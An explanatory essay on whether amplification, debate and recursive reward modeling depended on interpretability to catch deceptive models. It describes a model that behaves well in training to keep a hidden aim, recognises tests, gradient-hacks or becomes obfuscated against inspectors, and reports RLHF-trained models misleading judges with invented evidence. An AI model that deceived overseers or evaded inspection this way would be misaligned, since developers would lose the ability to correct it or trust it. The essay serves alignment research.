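# Did Black-Box AI Alignment Proposals Depend on Interpretability?

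## The proposals and the worry about deceptive models

AI alignment is the attempt to get AI systems to do what their developers and users intend. Most current systems are built with machine learning. Developers choose an objective, such as a score, and a training algorithm adjusts a neural network's weights (the many numbers inside it) until its outputs score well. Nobody writes the finished program by hand, and it is hard to work out from the weights how it reaches its answers. One line of alignment research tries to improve the feedback a model receives in training. Another, interpretability, tries to read the weights and the activations (the intermediate values the network computes while producing an answer) to learn what the model represents or aims at. Older texts call interpretability methods "transparency tools".

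Between 2016 and 2020, researchers, many of them at OpenAI and DeepMind, proposed ways to train very capable systems safely through better feedback. The best known are iterated amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling. Hubinger (2020) compared such proposals in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, and remarked in the discussion that followed that all eleven needed some interpretability.

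### Where human feedback runs out

A training algorithm needs a signal that separates good outputs from bad ones. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) sorted tasks by where that signal can come from. In Go, a program can compute who won. For labelling photographs, a person can supply the signal. Neither source works for designing a transit system, setting economic policy or defending a large computer network. They call such tasks "beyond human scale" because one person can't do them or take in enough of the situation to judge how well a machine does them. Building the transit system and seeing how it performs would provide a signal, but each data point would take about ten years.

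*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the same progression in terms of what people can still contribute. People can show a robot how to pick up a block. They can't show a robot with an unfamiliar body how to do a backflip, but they can recognize a good one. On harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for them to notice without help.

Developers who reach that point usually fall back on a proxy they can measure. Christiano and colleagues give the example of user satisfaction, which tracks long-term benefit to society fairly well until a system optimizes hard for it. The system may then keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

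Experiments have shown something similar. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way to train on human judgment, people rate or compare outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their verdicts, and the main model is trained to score highly with the reward model. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, then hired people to judge outputs from before and after training. The judges had three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program. Training raised their approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the set-up, but barely raised the share of correct outputs. The share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version of the reading task, and by 18.3 points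 in programming. The trained models cited cherry-picked or invented evidence, and wrote partly wrong programs that still passed the judges' own tests.

The judges in this study had limited time, and the programming reward only stood in for human evaluation. A program earned the reward by passing the two simplest tests, because Wen and colleagues had seen that people mostly check code with simple tests. Careful readers without a time limit had settled the correct answers to the reading questions, so people could answer them given enough time. The study is therefore good evidence of what happens when judges lack time, and it is a natural inference that the same would happen when they lack ability.

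### Three ways to help the judge

Amplification relies on the idea that a person can handle harder questions with assistants than alone, and it uses copies of the model being trained as the assistants. Hubinger writes the central step as an operator, Amp(M), in which a human H answers a question with access to a model M. The simplest version, imitative amplification, trains M to imitate Amp(M), then repeats the process with the improved M.

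Christiano and colleagues give the example of deciding which of two designs for a city's transit system is better. H asks three copies of M one smaller question each: which design is more useful to riders, which costs less in total, and what could go wrong with each. Suppose the copies answer that the first design serves more people, that the second is a fifth cheaper, and that the first depends on a difficult tunnel. H weighs these answers, which takes value judgments as well as facts, and picks the second design. That verdict is Amp(M)'s answer, and the training algorithm adjusts M to produce it when given only the original question. In other training steps, H does the same for the smaller questions, splitting "which is more useful?" into questions about particular groups of riders, expected demand and likely delays.

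The gain compounds with each round. At the start M is useless, so H answers alone and M learns to match one person. If H always asks three questions and M imitates perfectly, H then consults three copies of M, each worth one person, which makes four people's worth of thought. The next round gives 1 + 3 × 4 = 13, and the two after that give 40 and 121. The ideal end point is a model that already equals Amp(M), so that amplifying it adds nothing. Christiano calls this limit HCH, "Humans Consulting HCH", an enormous tree of people consulting one another. Reaching it exactly would take unlimited data, model size and training time. M need not reason the way the tree does, which Christiano and colleagues count as an advantage because solving a problem in separate pieces is often much less efficient than solving it whole.

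Their experiments tested the training loop on five kinds of puzzle. In one, the model had to work out where an item ends up after a fixed shuffle of 64 items is repeated, say, 40 times, a question that splits into two about 20 repetitions. The models learned almost as fast as models trained on the correct answers. But a hand-coded program did the splitting in place of a human, and Christiano and colleagues say the results provide no evidence on whether people can split up real problems.

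In debate, two copies of a model each answer a question, then take turns making short statements to a human judge, who picks the side that gave the most true and useful information. One side's win is the other's loss, so training rewards each for exposing the other's errors. In an example from Irving and colleagues, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, Bob wins, and the judge has followed only one line of argument out of everything that could be said about the two places. The scheme depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical matter. In 2018, their support for it was partly mathematical.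 A judge limited to quick computations who checks a single proposed answer can settle the problems whose solutions are quick to verify (the class NP). The same judge watching perfect debaters can settle every problem solvable with a modest amount of memory, however long the computation takes (the class PSPACE). They also ran one small experiment, in which two agents argued over an image of a handwritten digit before an automatic judge that saw only six pixels. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

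*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) builds on ordinary reward modeling, in which a reward model learns from a user's feedback and then provides the reward for training an agent. For outcomes that the user can't evaluate alone, the paper proposes that an agent trained earlier on a narrower task help the user evaluate the next agent. If the next agent's task is to write a fantasy novel, reading every attempt would take the user far too long, so an assistant summarizes the plot, checks the grammar, traces how the characters develop and comments on the prose, and the user gives feedback with that help. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and the user can train the assistant by reward modeling too. The method assumes that judging a result is usually easier than producing it. It also needs the evaluation to cover everything that matters,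 since the new agent may push any neglected aspect in an arbitrary direction. Leike and colleagues left open whether an assistant's mistakes would grow into larger ones in the agent it helps to train. They class the method as a form of amplification that uses reward modeling instead of imitation.

### What good feedback leaves open

Even if one of these schemes works and the judge's verdicts are sound, so that training rewards the right things, the trained model may aim at something else that happened to earn the same reward. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) separates two problems. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing a training objective that would give people what they want if a model truly pursued it. Inner alignment is the problem of getting the trained model to pursue that objective. The second problem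 is most serious when the network is itself an optimizer, meaning that it searches through possible actions or plans for those that score well by some objective represented inside it. Training, rather than a programmer, selects this inner objective, based on how well it performs on the training data.

Their simplest illustration is an agent that learns to find the door in a maze. All the doors in training are red, so "reach the door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may go to the red objects as skillfully as it went to the doors in training.

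A deceptive model is a worse case. In one example, a robot starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three board. Training rewards it for reaching the top left corner, A, in as few steps as possible, but its own aim is to reach the top right corner, B, in as many of its five runs as it can. If the robot makes a wrong move in either of the first two runs, the training algorithm replaces its aim with the intended one. After the second run, nobody changes its aim again. The robot knows all of this. If it heads for B in the first or second run, it gets there only once, because it then goes to A in every later run. If it goes to A in both, the training algorithm finds nothing to correct, and the robot can go to B in the last three runs. It therefore reaches B most often by passing every training episode and keeping the wrong aim.

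A model benefits from the pretense only under certain conditions, and Hubinger and colleagues list three. First, its aim must extend past the next adjustment of its weights. A robot that cared only about the current run would go straight to B, and training would correct it. Second, the model must have some idea of what training selects for, or it would see no reason to give up B in the early runs. Third, it must expect the threat of correction to end eventually, either because training ends or because of something the model does. Their example assumes all three conditions, along with the wrong aim. It shows that good behavior can be the best strategy for a model with bad aims, but not how often training would produce such a model. In 2019 they presented deception as a hypothetical phenomenon.

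A tester can expose the maze agent by painting a door blue, since that agent isn't trying to pass a test. The deceptive robot behaves well because it believes it can still be corrected, so it will also behave well in any test it mistakes for training. During the first two runs, it moves exactly as a robot that aims at A would. Both robots contain the information that A is the rewarded corner. In the honest robot that information has become the goal, while the deceptive one holds it as a fact about its surroundings and uses it to pursue a different goal.

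### Two senses of "black-box"

Much of the dispute over Hubinger's remark is about the word "black-box", which people use in two ways. In software testing, it describes what a method has access to. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to choose inputs, run the system and analyze the outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the activations, the gradients (which training uses to update the weights) and the freedom to train the model further. Some forms of access fall in between, such as seeing the probability that the model gives to each possible output. In this sense, a judge who reads a debate uses a black-box method, and so does an overseer who reads the reasoning a model writes before its answer, because that reasoning is also output. An overseer who studies activations uses a white-box method.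 Every training algorithm needs access to the weights, so whether a method counts as black-box depends on the evidence the overseer uses to judge the model.

In the other usage, "black-box" describes a plan that would work whatever goes on inside the network. Such a plan makes sense if a researcher expects powerful AI to arrive as a very large network trained by familiar methods, without anyone understanding it well enough to design safety into its internals. Amplification and debate are black-box in this sense. Amplification lets the trained model find its own route to an answer, and Irving and colleagues emphasize that debate does not restrict how the agents are built.

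A plan of this sort can still include white-box methods. Developers can design a training scheme assuming they won't understand the model, then use whatever interpretability tools they have on the trained model. Conversely, it is just as ordinary for an engineer who knows a program line by line to test it only by feeding it inputs. So calling the 2018 proposals "black-box" may mean that their overseers would never look inside the model, or only that their designers did not count on understanding it. The second claim can be true even if the first is false.

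Three questions remain about the remark. Did amplification, debate and similar proposals need interpretability to rule out a deceptive model? If they did, was the need hidden, or had their proposers stated it openly? And could something else meet that need, such as questioning the model about what it knows, reading its written reasoning, or correcting its mistakes as they appear in uses where no single mistake is a disaster?

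## What the original authors said about looking inside the model

Dependence on interpretability would be covert if the people who proposed amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling relied on it without telling their readers. The texts of 2016 to 2018 contain some open statements that interpretability is needed, and some passages that name a problem it could help solve and leave that problem to other work. Only the 2018 paper on amplification doesn't mention interpretability at all, and its first author, Paul Christiano, had already written about it at length elsewhere.

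### Knowing how the model reached its answer

In 2016, Christiano worried that an overseer might misjudge a model's output because the overseer lacks information the model has. He called closing this gap "informed oversight". In one of his examples, developers train an agent to produce original art. To tell whether a painting is original, the overseer has to know which existing works influenced it, and the painting itself may not show that. Some agents leave a trace the overseer can check, for instance by looking pictures up in an external memory. But if the agent has memorized features of particular artworks in its weights, Christiano wrote, the overseer would need new techniques to recover that information. He called informed oversight the most serious problem for his approach, tried fixes that relied on transparency, and found that none worked.

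Christiano also wanted to see the model's thinking for security reasons. A strong agent may find outputs that earn a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the overseer's judgment, and the overseer can't defend every weak point in advance. His main hope was an overseer that is smarter than the agent and can also see some of its thinking. It could then notice which attack the agent had chosen and focus on stopping it.

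Informed oversight differs from interpretability, though. In a later exchange, Christiano told a reader that amplification needs a solution to informed oversight to be a good training scheme, but that the solution might not look like what people normally call transparency. For instance, an overseer might get the information by questioning the model. So he openly said that the overseer needs to know what the model knows, and reading the network was one way to find out.

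Leike and colleagues made interpreting the agent's internals an optional part of recursive reward modeling. They list a network's activations, along with machine code and corporate computer networks, among the things that people can't easily evaluate without help. An assistant trained earlier could help by interpreting the new agent's internals or by summarizing large amounts of data.

Leike and colleagues return to the point when they compare their method with training a model to copy an expert's reasoning step by step. Their example is the question of how many pineapples there are in Denmark, which an expert might split into the population, the number of pineapples an average Dane eats in a year, and how long people store them. A model that learns to reason this way gives the user steps to inspect. They grant that this method aims at better interpretability and greater trust than recursive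 reward modeling, but suspect that it might not be economically competitive. In recursive reward modeling, users only have to evaluate outcomes. Users can also give feedback on the thinking behind an outcome, but Leike and colleagues warn that this may be difficult in practice if the agent is not very interpretable. A reader in 2018 could see that they were giving up some insight into the agent for performance.

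The debate paper by Irving and colleagues goes further in one respect by describing a variant in which each debater receives the other's activations from earlier turns as well as its statements. They wrote that this would make intentional lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. Suppose Alice tells the judge no passport can arrive in time for Bali, while her activations show that she knows about the expedited service. Bob would know she was lying, but he would still have to convince a judge who sees only the statements. Irving and colleagues also wanted training to treat the shared activations as fixed, because otherwise it could shape Alice's thoughts to manipulate Bob.

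In this white-box method, another AI reads the model's internals. Irving and colleagues offered it as a refinement and did not claim that debate needs it. Their main reason was to make good play easier to learn, since debaters who can't see each other's thoughts are playing something closer to a game with hidden information.

### Preventing rare disasters

By 2017, Christiano had divided alignment work into separate directions, including amplification, reward learning and reliability. He wrote about reliability in a February 2018 essay, three months before the debate paper and eight months before the amplification paper. Training usually ensures good average performance in situations like those in training. Christiano argued that this isn't enough for a system powerful enough to cause irreversible damage quickly, because a single failure in an unfamiliar situation could be a disaster.

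He was mostly concerned with what he called malign failures, in which a model applies its intelligence to doing something actively bad. He assumed an overseer significantly smarter than the model, which he hoped amplification would provide. Such an overseer could plausibly recognize a disastrous output, perhaps with the help of a solution to informed oversight. The remaining task was to find a model that never produces an output the overseer would recognize as disastrous. He discussed three existing kinds of technique for this.

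In adversarial training, a second system, the adversary, searches for inputs that make the model fail, and the developers then train the model on what it finds. The search can always miss something. In Christiano's example, finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds, so the tenth takes about 17 minutes and the fortieth about 35,000 years. The world is far more complex than any training process, so the model would eventually fail on inputs that the search had never reached. Christiano hoped that researchers could make the search easier, for instance by giving the adversary more to work with. He also thought this kind of training might converge slowly or not at all, but considered that less likely to be fatal.

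Verification means proving that no input makes the system behave badly. Large networks make such proofs hard, but Christiano thought that this might be manageable if developers trained the model to be easy to verify and only tried to prove some undemanding property of it. A proof also needs an exact specification of bad behavior, and at first sight he considered this an unfixable obstacle. He suggested three ways around it:

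- Developers could use a learned model of the overseer as the specification. It would never have to run in deployment, so it could be much slower and more reliable than the model it checks.
- With amplification, they could start from a trusted model of the first step and use verification to build a trusted model at each later one. The first step would still need some other guarantee.
- They could also do without an explicit specification and let an adversary search a larger set of possible attacks, including some that no real input corresponds to, if the larger set is easier to search.

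Christiano found none of these satisfactory alone, but they left him optimistic that verification could be useful.

Christiano wrote most directly about deception when discussing transparency. He imagines aliens who breed humans over generations to solve the aliens' mathematical problems. From behavior alone, the aliens might conclude that these humans faithfully solve whatever problem they are given. If the aliens could look inside the humans' heads, they might learn that the humans do so only because they believe they will die otherwise, and would act very differently if they saw a chance to escape. These humans meet the description of a deceptive model, and the essay predates *Risks from Learned Optimization* by more than a year. Christiano was hopeful about catching such cases because he thought a malign failure has to use abilities that the model already uses in training.

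Christiano saw two difficulties with transparency. The first is that understanding what a model is thinking probably takes someone much smarter than the model, so he looked to amplification to keep the overseer ahead. Transparency therefore needs amplification to keep working on smarter models, and amplification in turn needs a technique such as transparency to be safe. The second difficulty is deciding what to do after finding a failure. Developers could train the model on the failures they find, but after many rounds this might remove the failures they can understand and leave the ones they can't. Christiano advised developers to treat one potential catastrophic failure as a near miss and seriously rework the project, unless they had great faith in their methods.

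The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano later founded, has kept transparency central to its plans. It hopes to describe the algorithms inside a model during training, flag deceptive alignment and train the model against those flags. It would also estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe and continue training until the estimate is acceptably low. Christiano worried about this kind of training in 2018. In response, ARC aims for an estimator that holds up against a model optimized to fool it, but for now this is a research goal.

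Christiano wrote that if aligning AI systems built with familiar machine learning turned out to be impossible, the difficulty of getting good behavior in the worst case would be one of the most likely reasons. All three kinds of technique seemed very difficult to him, but he thought they complemented one another and had found no convincing reason to give up on any of them. He described himself as an outsider who did not work on any of them. One reader doubted that the techniques could provide the guarantee he wanted, because transparency might add some safety without showing every possible failure in a form people understand.

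The essay therefore calls for something beyond better feedback, but not for interpretability in particular. Adversarial training can work from inputs and outputs alone. Verification uses the weights, but a proof that no input leads to disaster need not reveal what the model aims at. A close reader of Christiano in 2018 would have concluded that amplification needed a robustness technique, and that transparency was one of three candidates.

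The debate paper contains a similar but much shorter disclaimer. Irving and colleagues expected to need other methods even if debate works, and wrote that "debate is not designed as a solution to robustness issues". They said debate does not address adversarial examples (inputs crafted to make a model fail), changes between training and use, or safe exploration (trying out new behavior without causing harm). They also warned that training could be unsafe even if the final debaters are aligned. They did not say which other methods would be needed, and interpretability is not on their list of future work.

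Leike and colleagues wrote that even if reward modeling succeeded, people would need additional techniques to be confident in the agent. They described five avenues: design choices, testing, interpretability, formal verification and theoretical guarantees. They considered deep networks mostly black boxes and very hard to understand, but early interpretability work gave them some optimism. This work included studies of what agents attend to when they make decisions and attempts to translate activations into ordinary language.

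They hoped that developers could eventually give outsiders a "safety certificate" for an agent. This might be a score on a secret test, evidence from interpretability or a formal proof that a machine can check, so a certificate could rest on behavior alone. Their standard was also lower than that of Christiano, who wanted a model that never fails disastrously. They considered complete trust impossible and unnecessary, and aimed only for enough trust to say confidently that new systems are more aligned than current ones. Interpretability helps in meeting this standard, but the lower bar makes it easier to see why they did not call it indispensable.

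### Models with aims of their own

A general remark about robustness does not show that the writer had a deceptive model in mind. The three 2018 papers differ more on deceptive models than on robustness.

Irving and colleagues come closest, considering a misaligned debater that tries to manipulate the judge into doing something dangerous. Their defense is to keep statements short, so that manipulation takes several of them and the opponent has time to point it out. An agent that is still learning to manipulate might also be detected, for example because it starts to win whenever it speaks first. But they add that such signs would not reveal a "treacherous turn", in which the first successful manipulation sets the agent free. The term is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's, and describes roughly what a deceptive model does when it stops pretending.

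Irving and colleagues do not say how to prevent it. Letting the debaters read each other's activations might help, but only if the debater who discovers a lie wants to expose it. Two copies of one deceptive model might share an aim that matters more to them than winning a debate. Irving and colleagues also note that the debate is unnecessary after training, because the model's opening answer is enough. A deployed model would then have no opponent to object, and safety would depend on the model behaving as it did in training.

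In the amplification paper, Christiano and colleagues do not discuss deceptive models or interpretability. They compare a group of copies of the model to a human organization and argue that the copies are easier to coordinate, partly because training prepares every copy only to solve the problem it is given. They conclude, "We don't need to manage incentives, politics, or conflicting preferences". This assumes that the model has no aims beyond its training objective, which the worry about inner alignment calls into question. Their list of simplifications covers the hand-coded program that replaces the human, the use of puzzles with known answers, the training method and the choice of questions, but does not mention the model's aims.

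The paper does not cite Christiano's February essay either, probably because its scope is narrow, so someone who read only the paper would not learn that its first author saw a possibly fatal obstacle. Its larger claim is also modest. Christiano and colleagues call amplification only a step towards addressing concerns about the long-term impact of AI, by reducing reliance on crude proxies.

The critics' best evidence comes from Leike and colleagues, who draw a conclusion about the agent's aims from the reward alone. They hoped that reward modeling would solve every problem caused by badly chosen incentives, including the "absent supervisor" problem, in which an agent has an incentive to cheat when nobody is watching. They support this with a short existence proof about the set of all histories (sequences of actions and observations) in which the agent behaves as people want. If the set isn't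 empty, some reward function gives reward only while the agent's history stays in the set, and an agent that follows an optimal policy for that reward will never leave it.

The proof applies to an agent that is optimal for the reward. Leike and colleagues knew that a trained agent may not be. They used the term "reward-result gap" for the difference between the reward model and the reward that the agent seems to be pursuing. They list causes such as sparse rewards, stalled training, too little exploration and conditions that change after training. To narrow the gap, they suggest adversarial training, better uncertainty estimates and changes to the assumptions built into the model. All of the causes they name make the agent fall short of the reward or misbehave in unfamiliar conditions. They do not consider a deceptive model, which would show no gap during training.

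They also write that if people understand and trust the reward model, then "we know what the agent is 'trying' to accomplish". The maze agent that learned to seek red things shows that this doesn't follow. The inference also requires that the agent has adopted the reward as its goal, and interpretability would be one way to check that. Because this premise is unstated, "covertly" has some basis here, but the omission looks like an oversight. Leike and colleagues had no reason to hide an interest in interpretability, since they discuss it openly in the same paper.

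### Stated, postponed or unmentioned

The charge that the research program as a whole depended on interpretability "covertly" is wrong. Christiano wrote in 2016 that it needed informed oversight and in February 2018 that it needed a robustness technique, before any of the three papers appeared. The charge is more reasonable against individual papers, since someone who read only the amplification paper would not have learned of either need.

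| Text | Problem it sets out to solve | What it contains about the model's internals | Need for interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano on informed oversight, 2016 | Judging an output without missing what the model knows | Fixes that use transparency, none of which works | Stated, as an unsolved problem |
| Christiano on worst-case performance, February 2018 | Preventing rare but disastrous failures | Transparency as one of three techniques, with an example of deception that only a look inside reveals | Stated, as one option among three |
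| Irving and colleagues, 2018 | Getting true and useful answers to questions that the judge can't settle alone | An optional variant in which debaters see each other's activations | Postponed: other methods must handle robustness, and interpretability is not named |
| Christiano and colleagues, 2018 | Finding a training signal for tasks beyond human scale | Only that the model need not reason in the way the human splits up the task | Unmentioned |
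| Leike and colleagues, 2018 | Learning what users want, including for outcomes they can't evaluate alone | Assistants may interpret the agent, feedback on its thinking is optional, and interpretability is one of five ways to build trust | Stated, as helpful but not required |

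## The case that every proposal needed transparency tools

The 2018 papers mostly left the prevention of rare disasters to other methods. In May 2020 Hubinger, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, tried to describe complete plans that included it. He complained that most earlier writing dealt with outer alignment and neglected inner alignment, so he assessed eleven proposals on both. He also asked whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could train each system without losing that lead, and whether the finished system could do the work people want from advanced AI.

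Hubinger's answer on inner alignment involves transparency tools in all eleven proposals. He said so explicitly only in the comments under the survey. When a reader asked which open problems deserved attention, he included better interpretability because the approaches "all require at least some degree of interpretability" for inner alignment to work.

### What the tools do in each proposal

In the table below, Amp(M) again means a human answering questions with the help of the model M. Relaxed adversarial training adds a penalty that grows with Amp(M)'s estimate of the probability that M will cause a catastrophe. Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, using rewards.

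| Proposal | Training signal | Robustness technique | Job of interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with transparency tools | Rewards in an environment where honesty, cooperation and accepting correction pay off | Humans test the finished model, partly by adversarial training | Reveal deception before release, so that developers can start over |
| Imitative amplification with intermittent oversight | Matching the answers of Amp(M) | Amp(M) inspects M between rounds | Let Amp(M) find deception, or confirm a property that rules it out |
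| Imitative amplification with relaxed adversarial training | Matching the answers of Amp(M) | Relaxed adversarial training | Give Amp(M) evidence for its estimate throughout training |
| Approval-based amplification | Winning the approval of Amp(M) | Relaxed adversarial training | The same, with a model that gains from fooling its judge |
| Microscope AI | Predicting a body of data | Developers halt if the model starts to optimize | Confirm that the model only predicts, then extract what it has learned |
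| STEM AI | Solving problems in science, engineering and mathematics | Developers confine the model's thinking to those subjects | Check that the model isn't thinking about anything else |
| Narrow reward modeling | A reward model that learns from human feedback in one domain | The agent halts in unfamiliar situations, and humans give feedback on internals | Let humans examine both the reward model and the agent |
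| Recursive reward modeling | A reward model that learns from the feedback of Amp(M) | Relaxed adversarial training of the agent and the reward model | Give Amp(M) evidence about both |
| Debate | Winning before a human judge | Debaters inspect each other | Let a debater find bad intentions in its opponent and show them to the judge |
| Amplification with an added reward | Matching Amp(M), plus the reward Amp(M) earns in some environment | Relaxed adversarial training | Give Amp(M) evidence about a model that also learns to influence a human |
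| Amplification alongside reinforcement learning | An agent earns rewards, while M matches Amp(M) and helps it predict the agent | Relaxed adversarial training of both, after which developers keep only M | Let Amp(M) foresee harm by the agent during training, and check M itself |

Microscope AI plainly depends on interpretability, because it produces nothing without transparency tools. The idea came from Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher then at OpenAI. Developers would train a network only to predict data, check that it isn't searching for plans of its own, and then study its internals to find out what it has learned. People would use that knowledge to make their own decisions, and the network itself would not act. Even with transparency tools, Hubinger was unsure that prediction can be cleanly separated from optimization. A model that can predict which action would be best for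 somebody probably has to run some kind of search.

STEM AI is a less clear case. It is attractive because a model with no knowledge of people would be much worse at tricking them, and developers could partly achieve that ignorance without interpretability by leaving people out of the training data. The proposal uses transparency tools to confirm that the model thinks only about its subject. Hubinger adds that this wouldn't quite be enough, because a model that thinks only about engineering might still build another model that thinks about other things.

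In the other nine proposals, the tools mainly guard against a model that pursues the wrong aim, especially a deceptive one. Another safeguard could conceivably replace the tools in these proposals, so it matters how the inspection is supposed to work.

### Inspecting the model between rounds

The simplest design is to inspect the model once, after training. Olah called this a "mulligan", a golf term for retaking a bad shot, because developers who find a problem can throw the model away and train another. Hubinger thought it quite plausible that this would catch a model like the maze agent, which learned to seek red things and isn't hiding it. He thought it unlikely to catch a deceptive model, because it could be very hard to build tools that work on a model actively trying to trick them. He concluded that developers would probably have to build the checks into training itself to deal with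 deception.

Imitative amplification proceeds in rounds, which gives transparency tools a natural place in it. In an idealized example, each human consults three copies of the model. If the current assistant, M₂, is worth four people, a human who consults three copies of it is worth thirteen. Training makes the next version, M₃, imitate that human's answers. Before M₃ becomes the assistant, the human uses M₂ to examine it with transparency tools and adversarial attacks. If they find a deceptive aim, the developers can repair the model or look for a different approach. If they find nothing, M₃ becomes the assistant and the next round begins.

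Training might make M₃ deceptive early in a round, after which M₃ may try to disguise its reasoning. Hubinger therefore wanted inspections frequent enough to catch deception as soon as it starts to appear. He considered the danger worse if the model is capable of "gradient hacking", which means behaving during training in ways that steer how the training algorithm changes its weights. Such a model could use the rest of the round to make itself harder to interpret.

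The human who inspects M₃ has the same assistant as the human whose answers M₃ learned to imitate, so the inspector is at least as strong as the imitation target. The inspector may still be weaker than M₃, though, because nothing establishes how the target compares with M₃. Hubinger explained this to a reader who thought the survey was contradicting itself.

M₃ could exceed its target because it has to be efficient to be worth building. Running a human and several assistants for every question is slow and expensive, so M₃ is useful only if it can produce the same answers with far less computation. To do that, it has to compress the work of the thirteen people into a shorter procedure. A model that has found such a procedure may be able to do things with it that the thirteen people can't do, including things they wouldn't recognize if they saw them in the network. This might not happen, but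 a version of M₃ that achieved no compression would be too expensive to compete, so the plan depends on compression even though it weakens the assurance.

Even a stronger inspector could fail to detect deception, because hiding a deceptive aim in a large network may be easier than finding it. Hubinger expected that which was easier would depend heavily on the transparency tools.

Another reader described how the inspection could fail even if M₂ had been loyal until then. Suppose M₃ realizes that its goals differ from those of the humans and decides to hide this. When the human asks M₂ to help work out whether M₃ is deceptive, M₂ may realize the same thing about itself and make the same decision. Hubinger agreed that this is a problem, and said M₂ was already unsafe before it had the thought, since it was loyal only because it hadn't thought things through. The inspection would have to recognize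 models in that condition as well, which he said could be quite difficult. He suggested that one way to do this is to look for something that deception requires, rather than for deception itself.

### Looking for myopia instead of deception

Hubinger's candidate was myopia. A myopic model picks each output by a fixed standard, such as how closely it matches what the ideal tree of humans would say, while a non-myopic model picks outputs for their later effects. In his example from amplification, M learns to predict the answers of a human who consults M, so a non-myopic M might give that human simpler, less useful advice to make the human easier to predict. A myopic M would have no reason to do this, since it judges each answer only by the fixed standard.

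In a 2020 Future of Life Institute interview, *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals*, Hubinger explained the logic of the substitution. Training could produce many different models, some of them deceptive. If it is hard to check whether a model is deceptive, the overseer can look for a larger set that contains all the deceptive models and whose membership is easier to check, then reject every model in it. This also rejects some harmless models, but that doesn't matter as long as enough capable models remain outside the set. Hubinger's larger set was the models that care about reward beyond the current episode, an episode being one complete run of a task.

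The robot on the three-by-three board shows why all deceptive models should fall into this set. Pretending helps it achieve its goal only because that goal depends on the later runs.

Checking for myopia should be easier than checking for deception. A model may reason deceptively only now and then, for instance when it sees a sign that the humans have stopped watching, so an inspector who looks at the wrong moment will miss it. Myopia concerns how the model chooses outputs in general, so an inspector should be able to look for it at almost any time. Long-range aims also come before deception, so an inspector who checks often enough can catch a model before it becomes deceptive. Myopia also addresses the case of M₂ in the reader's example, because a myopic model would not conclude that deception was a good strategy even if it thought the matter through.

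The proposal makes it easier to inspect a model's internals, but developers would still need to do so. They could test for myopia from the outside by offering the model a small reward now or a larger one in a later episode, but a model with long-range aims that recognized the test would take the small reward.

In 2020, Hubinger guessed that myopia would be easier to verify than the absence of deception, but how much easier was an open question. He said nobody yet knew whether myopia was a precise property that an algorithm could test for, or something a human would have to judge from the output of a transparency tool. A firmer answer, he said, would need better tools, a better understanding of the algorithms that models run, and better definitions of myopia.

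The difficulty also varies between proposals. In imitative or approval-based amplification, the training signal covers one answer at a time, so any sign of planning for later answers counts against the model. Recursive reward modeling may reward a whole sequence of actions, and a debater has to plan several statements ahead to win. In those cases the overseer has to allow planning up to the end of the episode and forbid planning past it. Hubinger thought this could be significantly harder to verify, because a model may not naturally stop planning exactly at the end of an episode.

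### Training on the inspector's verdict

Inspection between rounds can only find deception that has already formed. Relaxed adversarial training tries to prevent it from forming by training the model on the inspector's assessment. M is trained both to imitate Amp(M) and to lower the probability that Amp(M) assigns to M doing something catastrophic. If the inspector can recognize the first signs of long-term goals, every training step pushes the model away from them.

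In ordinary adversarial training, the adversary has to produce an actual input that makes the model fail, but some inputs are impossible to produce in advance. The standard example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose two prime factors nobody has published. A deceptive model could behave well until it reads those factors, and developers can't test it on them because they don't know them. In relaxed adversarial training, the adversary only has to describe the situation, here "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". The overseer then estimates how likely the situation is to come up in use, and how likely the model is to do something catastrophic if it does. The penalty is the product of these two probabilities.

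Nothing in this recipe mentions weights or activations, but an example with made-up numbers shows why relaxed adversarial training needs internal access and doesn't merely gain from it. Suppose the overseer of a deceptive model sees a 20 percent chance that somebody publishes the factors while the model is in use. The overseer has watched the model behave well but can't see how it works, and so allows a 1 percent chance that it would then turn on its users. The penalty is the product of the two, 0.2 percent. An honest model that behaves the same way and is just as opaque would get the same estimate and the same penalty, so training would not favor it over the deceptive one. The honest model's penalty will fall towards zero, and start to favor honesty, only if the overseer can see that nothing in the model responds to those factors.

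The overseer does have other sources of information. It can run the model on every situation developers can construct, which will reveal failures the model isn't trying to hide. It can also question the model. Amp(M) contains M as an assistant, so whatever M knows about its own intentions is in principle available to the overseer, but a deceptive M could lie about them. Developers could therefore run relaxed adversarial training without interpretability and expect some benefit. But Hubinger added this training to five of his proposals to protect against deception, and that protection needs evidence the model can't manipulate to its own advantage. Looking inside the model is the most obvious source of such evidence, and it would be the only one if nobody can find a way of questioning a model that makes honest answers its best policy.

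Training on the verdict also creates a problem that inspection between rounds mostly avoids. Suppose the inspector has learned that a certain pattern of activations means the model is planning for later episodes, and the penalty rises whenever that pattern appears. Training can lower the penalty by removing the planning or, without any intent on the model's part, by moving it into another pattern that the inspector doesn't recognize. Both changes lower the penalty equally, so the outcome depends on which one the training algorithm finds first. Hubinger warned that the result could be an obfuscated model, which passes inspection without meeting the condition simply because training optimized it to pass.

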